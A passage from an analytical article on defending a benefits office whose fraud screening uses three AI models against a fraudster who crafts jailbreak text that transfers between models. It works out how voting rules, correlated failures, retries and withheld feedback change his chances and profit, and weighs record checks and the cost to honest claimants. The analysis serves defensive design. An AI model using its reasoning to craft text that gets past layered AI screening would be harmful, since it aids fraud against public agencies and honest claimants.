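| Majority must approve | 1 − (1 − t)² | 19% | 84% |
| All must approve | t² | 1% | 36% |
| Model B alone | t | 10% | 60% |

Under random assignment, a third of claims go to A, which always pays, and the rest go to B or C, which each pay with probability t. Under the majority rule, the fraudster has A's vote and needs one more, so he fails only if B and C both reject the claim. If all three must approve, he needs both B and C to approve it as well.

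The majority rule is better for the office than random assignment only when t is below one third, the value at which the two formulas give the same result. Above that, the fraudster is too likely to fool a second model. The majority rule is also always worse than using B alone, though that comparison is a little unfair because the office doesn't know in advance which vendor's model the fraudster has learned to beat. If he had prepared his text on B, an office using only B would pay every time.

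Requiring all three approvals is the best rule in the table at both values of t, but it helps much less when transfer is high. It stops 99 of 100 such attacks at t = 0.1 and only 64 at t = 0.6.

### If B and C tend to fail together

Independence between B and C is a generous assumption, as the earlier experiments with programs and models suggest. The joint failure formula gives the chance that a text beats both when their failures have a correlation ρ:

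P(both B and C fail) = t² + ρ · t(1 − t)

With ρ = 0.5 and t = 0.1, the fraud succeeds under unanimity 5.5% of the time, compared with 1% if failures were independent. At t = 0.6, it succeeds 48% of the time, compared with 36%. Assuming independence therefore leads to a larger relative error for an office that expected little transfer.

Correlation has the opposite effect under the majority rule, because the fraudster already has A's approval and needs only one more, from either B or C. With ρ = 0.5, his success rate falls from 19% to 14.5% at t = 0.1, and from 84% to 72% at t = 0.6. If B and C always fail on the same texts, both rules let through 10% of attacks at t = 0.1 and 60% at t = 0.6. Random assignment still lets through 40% and 73% respectively, since only one model reads each claim.

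### Retries and reuse

A fraudster who fails can write another text that beats A and file it under another name. If each new text has an independent chance of success, his chance of at least one success in ten tries under unanimity is 10% at t = 0.1 and 99% at t = 0.6. Under the majority rule, it is 88% even at t = 0.1. Retrying would probably help him less in practice, because successes against real models cluster in certain cases, as Yin and colleagues found.

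Under random assignment, he can file the same text repeatedly until a claim reaches A, which happens within five filings 87% of the time. The office can prevent this by sending all of a person's claims to the same model, but a thief with many stolen identities would still get a new random assignment with each one.

The effect of reusing a text depends on the arrangement. Suppose each model reacts to a given text in the same way on every claim, which is only roughly true. Under random assignment, a text that gets past only model A earns money on a third of the claims that contain it. When all three models judge every claim, a text works on every claim or on none. Few texts get past all three (one in a hundred at t = 0.1), but one that does earns money on every claim until someone notices the pattern.

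### When the fraud pays

A fraudster who wants money will keep going only if he expects to receive more before detection than he spends on finding a text that works. In symbols, the fraud is profitable if

N · v > c / q

where

- N is the number of claims the office pays on a working text before it blocks the text,
- v is the average amount it pays on each claim before it stops,
- c is the cost of preparing one text that beats A and trying it on the office, and
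- q is the chance that such a text gets past the office.

He needs 1/q tries on average, so the search costs him c/q. Suppose c is $500, v is $3,000 and further claims with a working text cost him nothing. These amounts are also invented. An expert may take minutes or many hours to find a jailbreak, so c could vary widely.

| Rule | Search cost, t = 0.1 | Claims needed for a profit | Search cost, t = 0.6 | Claims needed for a profit |
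|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority must approve | $2,632 | 1 | $595 | 1 |
| All must approve | $50,000 | 17 | $1,389 | 1 |

The fraudster has to reuse his text before he profits only if the office requires unanimity and attacks rarely transfer between the models. He would then need seventeen claims, which is fewer than the 29 states that paid on that one Social Security number in 2020. Those states paid an average of about $7,700, and at that amount he would need only seven claims.

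The $50,000 search cost also assumes that he has to file a claim to test each text. Renting the same models and testing privately would cost him far less than $500 a text, so the office can't rely on that figure unless its setup is hard to imitate.

### Raising the cost and lowering the reward

Limits on resubmission mainly raise c. If the office accepts one claim per person and one person per bank account, every new try requires another identity and another account. If that raised c from $500 to $800, the fraudster would need 27 successful claims instead of 17 under unanimity at t = 0.1. The limit on accounts also lowers N, because he needs a separate account for each claim he files with a working text. A cap on the number of tries lowers his chance of ever finding a working text. With three tries, he finds one 3% of the time at t = 0.1, but 74% of the time at t = 0.6.

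The office can make the fraudster need more tries by not telling claimants which model objected. If it did tell them, then at t = 0.1 he could vary one passage until it beat B, which would take ten tries on average, then keep that passage and spend another ten on C. He would need about 20 tries instead of 100, and his search would cost $10,000 instead of $50,000. This assumes that the passages do not interfere with each other, though the joined suffixes of 2023 sometimes did. At t = 0.6 he needs only about three tries even without the details, so withholding them achieves little.

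An honest claimant needs to know why the office refused a claim so they can correct it or appeal. The office can tell the claimant that it could not confirm their last day of work, and leave out which model flagged the claim and which sentence prompted the flag.

Delaying payment lowers v only if the office uses the delay to check the claim. If it holds the money for two weeks without checking and then pays the arrears, the fraudster receives the same amount slightly later. If the office detects 60% of false claims during those two weeks, the average payment per claim falls from $3,000 to $1,200, and the fraudster must get 42 claims past the models instead of 17.

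Blocking a fraudulent payment is also better than trying to recover it. DOL OIG found that states did not consistently use the recovery methods that the law required, and that some states' laws limit how long after a decision they may reopen it. But delays hurt people who need the money for rent. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* lists the duty to pay benefits promptly among the long-standing difficulties in preventing fraud.

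Checking claims against an official record lowers the chance of success for every fraudulent claim, including those whose text already gets past all the models. Suppose conventional software compares the claimed last day of work with the employer's wage reports, and a false date passes this check 10% of the time. At t = 0.6 under unanimity, q falls from 36% to 3.6%, so the search costs about $13,900 instead of $1,389. The successful try still pays $3,000, but each later claim brings in only $300 on average, because nine in ten fail the check. The fraudster must then file 37 more claims to break even.

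Adding a fourth vendor would do much less. If the text had the same independent 0.6 probability of beating the fourth model, the search would cost $2,315, and the fraudster would still profit from his first successful claim. Rewriting his letter would not defeat the record check, because its software uses only the date from the letter.

Real checks can be much weaker than this one. In September 2020, the hub flagged 39.7% of suspect claims. A check that caught only that share of false claims would reduce the fraudster's success about as much as adding one more model with t = 0.6. A wage report that reaches the office only after the quarter ends cannot stop the first weeks of payments. A fraudster who learns which facts the office checks can lie about others instead.

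The choice of record matters most against stolen identities. Confirming that a name belongs to a Social Security number does not stop a thief who has both. The office needs a fact that the thief cannot get from a breach, such as whether the same person is claiming in another state, or whether the employer confirms that the job ended. A multistate check would have been particularly effective against the Social Security number used in 40 states. If every state had taken part and the check had worked, it could have flagged the second claim, and N would have fallen from 29 to about one.

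### The price for honest claimants

Stricter approval rules also refuse more people who are entitled to benefits. Suppose each of the three models wrongly refuses 5% of honest claims and their errors are independent.

| How the office decides | Honest claims refused | Out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any model may approve | 0.01% | about 13 |
| Random assignment to one model | 5% | 5,000 |
| Majority must approve | 0.7% | 725 |
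| All must approve | 14.3% | 14,263 |

The last figure is 1 − 0.95³. If the models tended to refuse the same honest claims, the office would refuse fewer honest claimants, down to 5% if the errors overlapped completely. When all three models must approve a claim, correlated errors on honest claims therefore reduce wrongful refusals, but correlated failures on hostile texts let more fraud through. An office cannot infer one correlation from the other, so it has to measure both.

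Of the rules that offer any protection against this fraudster, the majority rule wrongly flags by far the fewest honest claims. An office that faces mostly clumsy fraud might reasonably prefer it. If attacks transfer often, though, it lets through more fraud than picking a model at random.

The office can avoid most of the wrong refusals by passing a claim to a caseworker whenever the models disagree. Of the honest claims, it would then automatically refuse only the 13 that all three models reject, and caseworkers would review another 14,250. At half an hour each, the reviews would take about 7,100 hours, or roughly four full-time posts.

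Suppose the office also receives 1,000 hostile claims with t = 0.1. On average, the models would disagree on 990 of them, which would go to a caseworker, and the office would pay the other ten. Caseworkers would find fraud in only about one disputed file in fifteen, and they might stop looking closely after approving many honest claims in a row. At t = 0.6, all three models would approve 360 of the hostile claims without a caseworker seeing them.

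Record checks can also reject honest people. The Social Security Administration (SSA) compares names and numbers from outside parties with its own file of people who have Social Security numbers. Its Office of the Inspector General (SSA OIG) found that the software did not always accept minor differences in a name. Looser matching rules or better analysis could have verified all 30 reports that the auditors examined, but they chose those reports deliberately, so the result does not show how often such errors occur. SSA OIG's *Report Finds SSA Could Improve the Administration of Its Programs* (2026) estimates that a 1% increase in verified matches could mean millions more each year.

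A benefits office should therefore treat a failed match as a reason to look further, not as proof of fraud. If it asks the claimant for a document to explain the difference, it is again relying on something the claimant supplied. A caseworker can instead ask the employer or the agency that keeps the record, using contact details from the office's own files rather than the claimant's letter.
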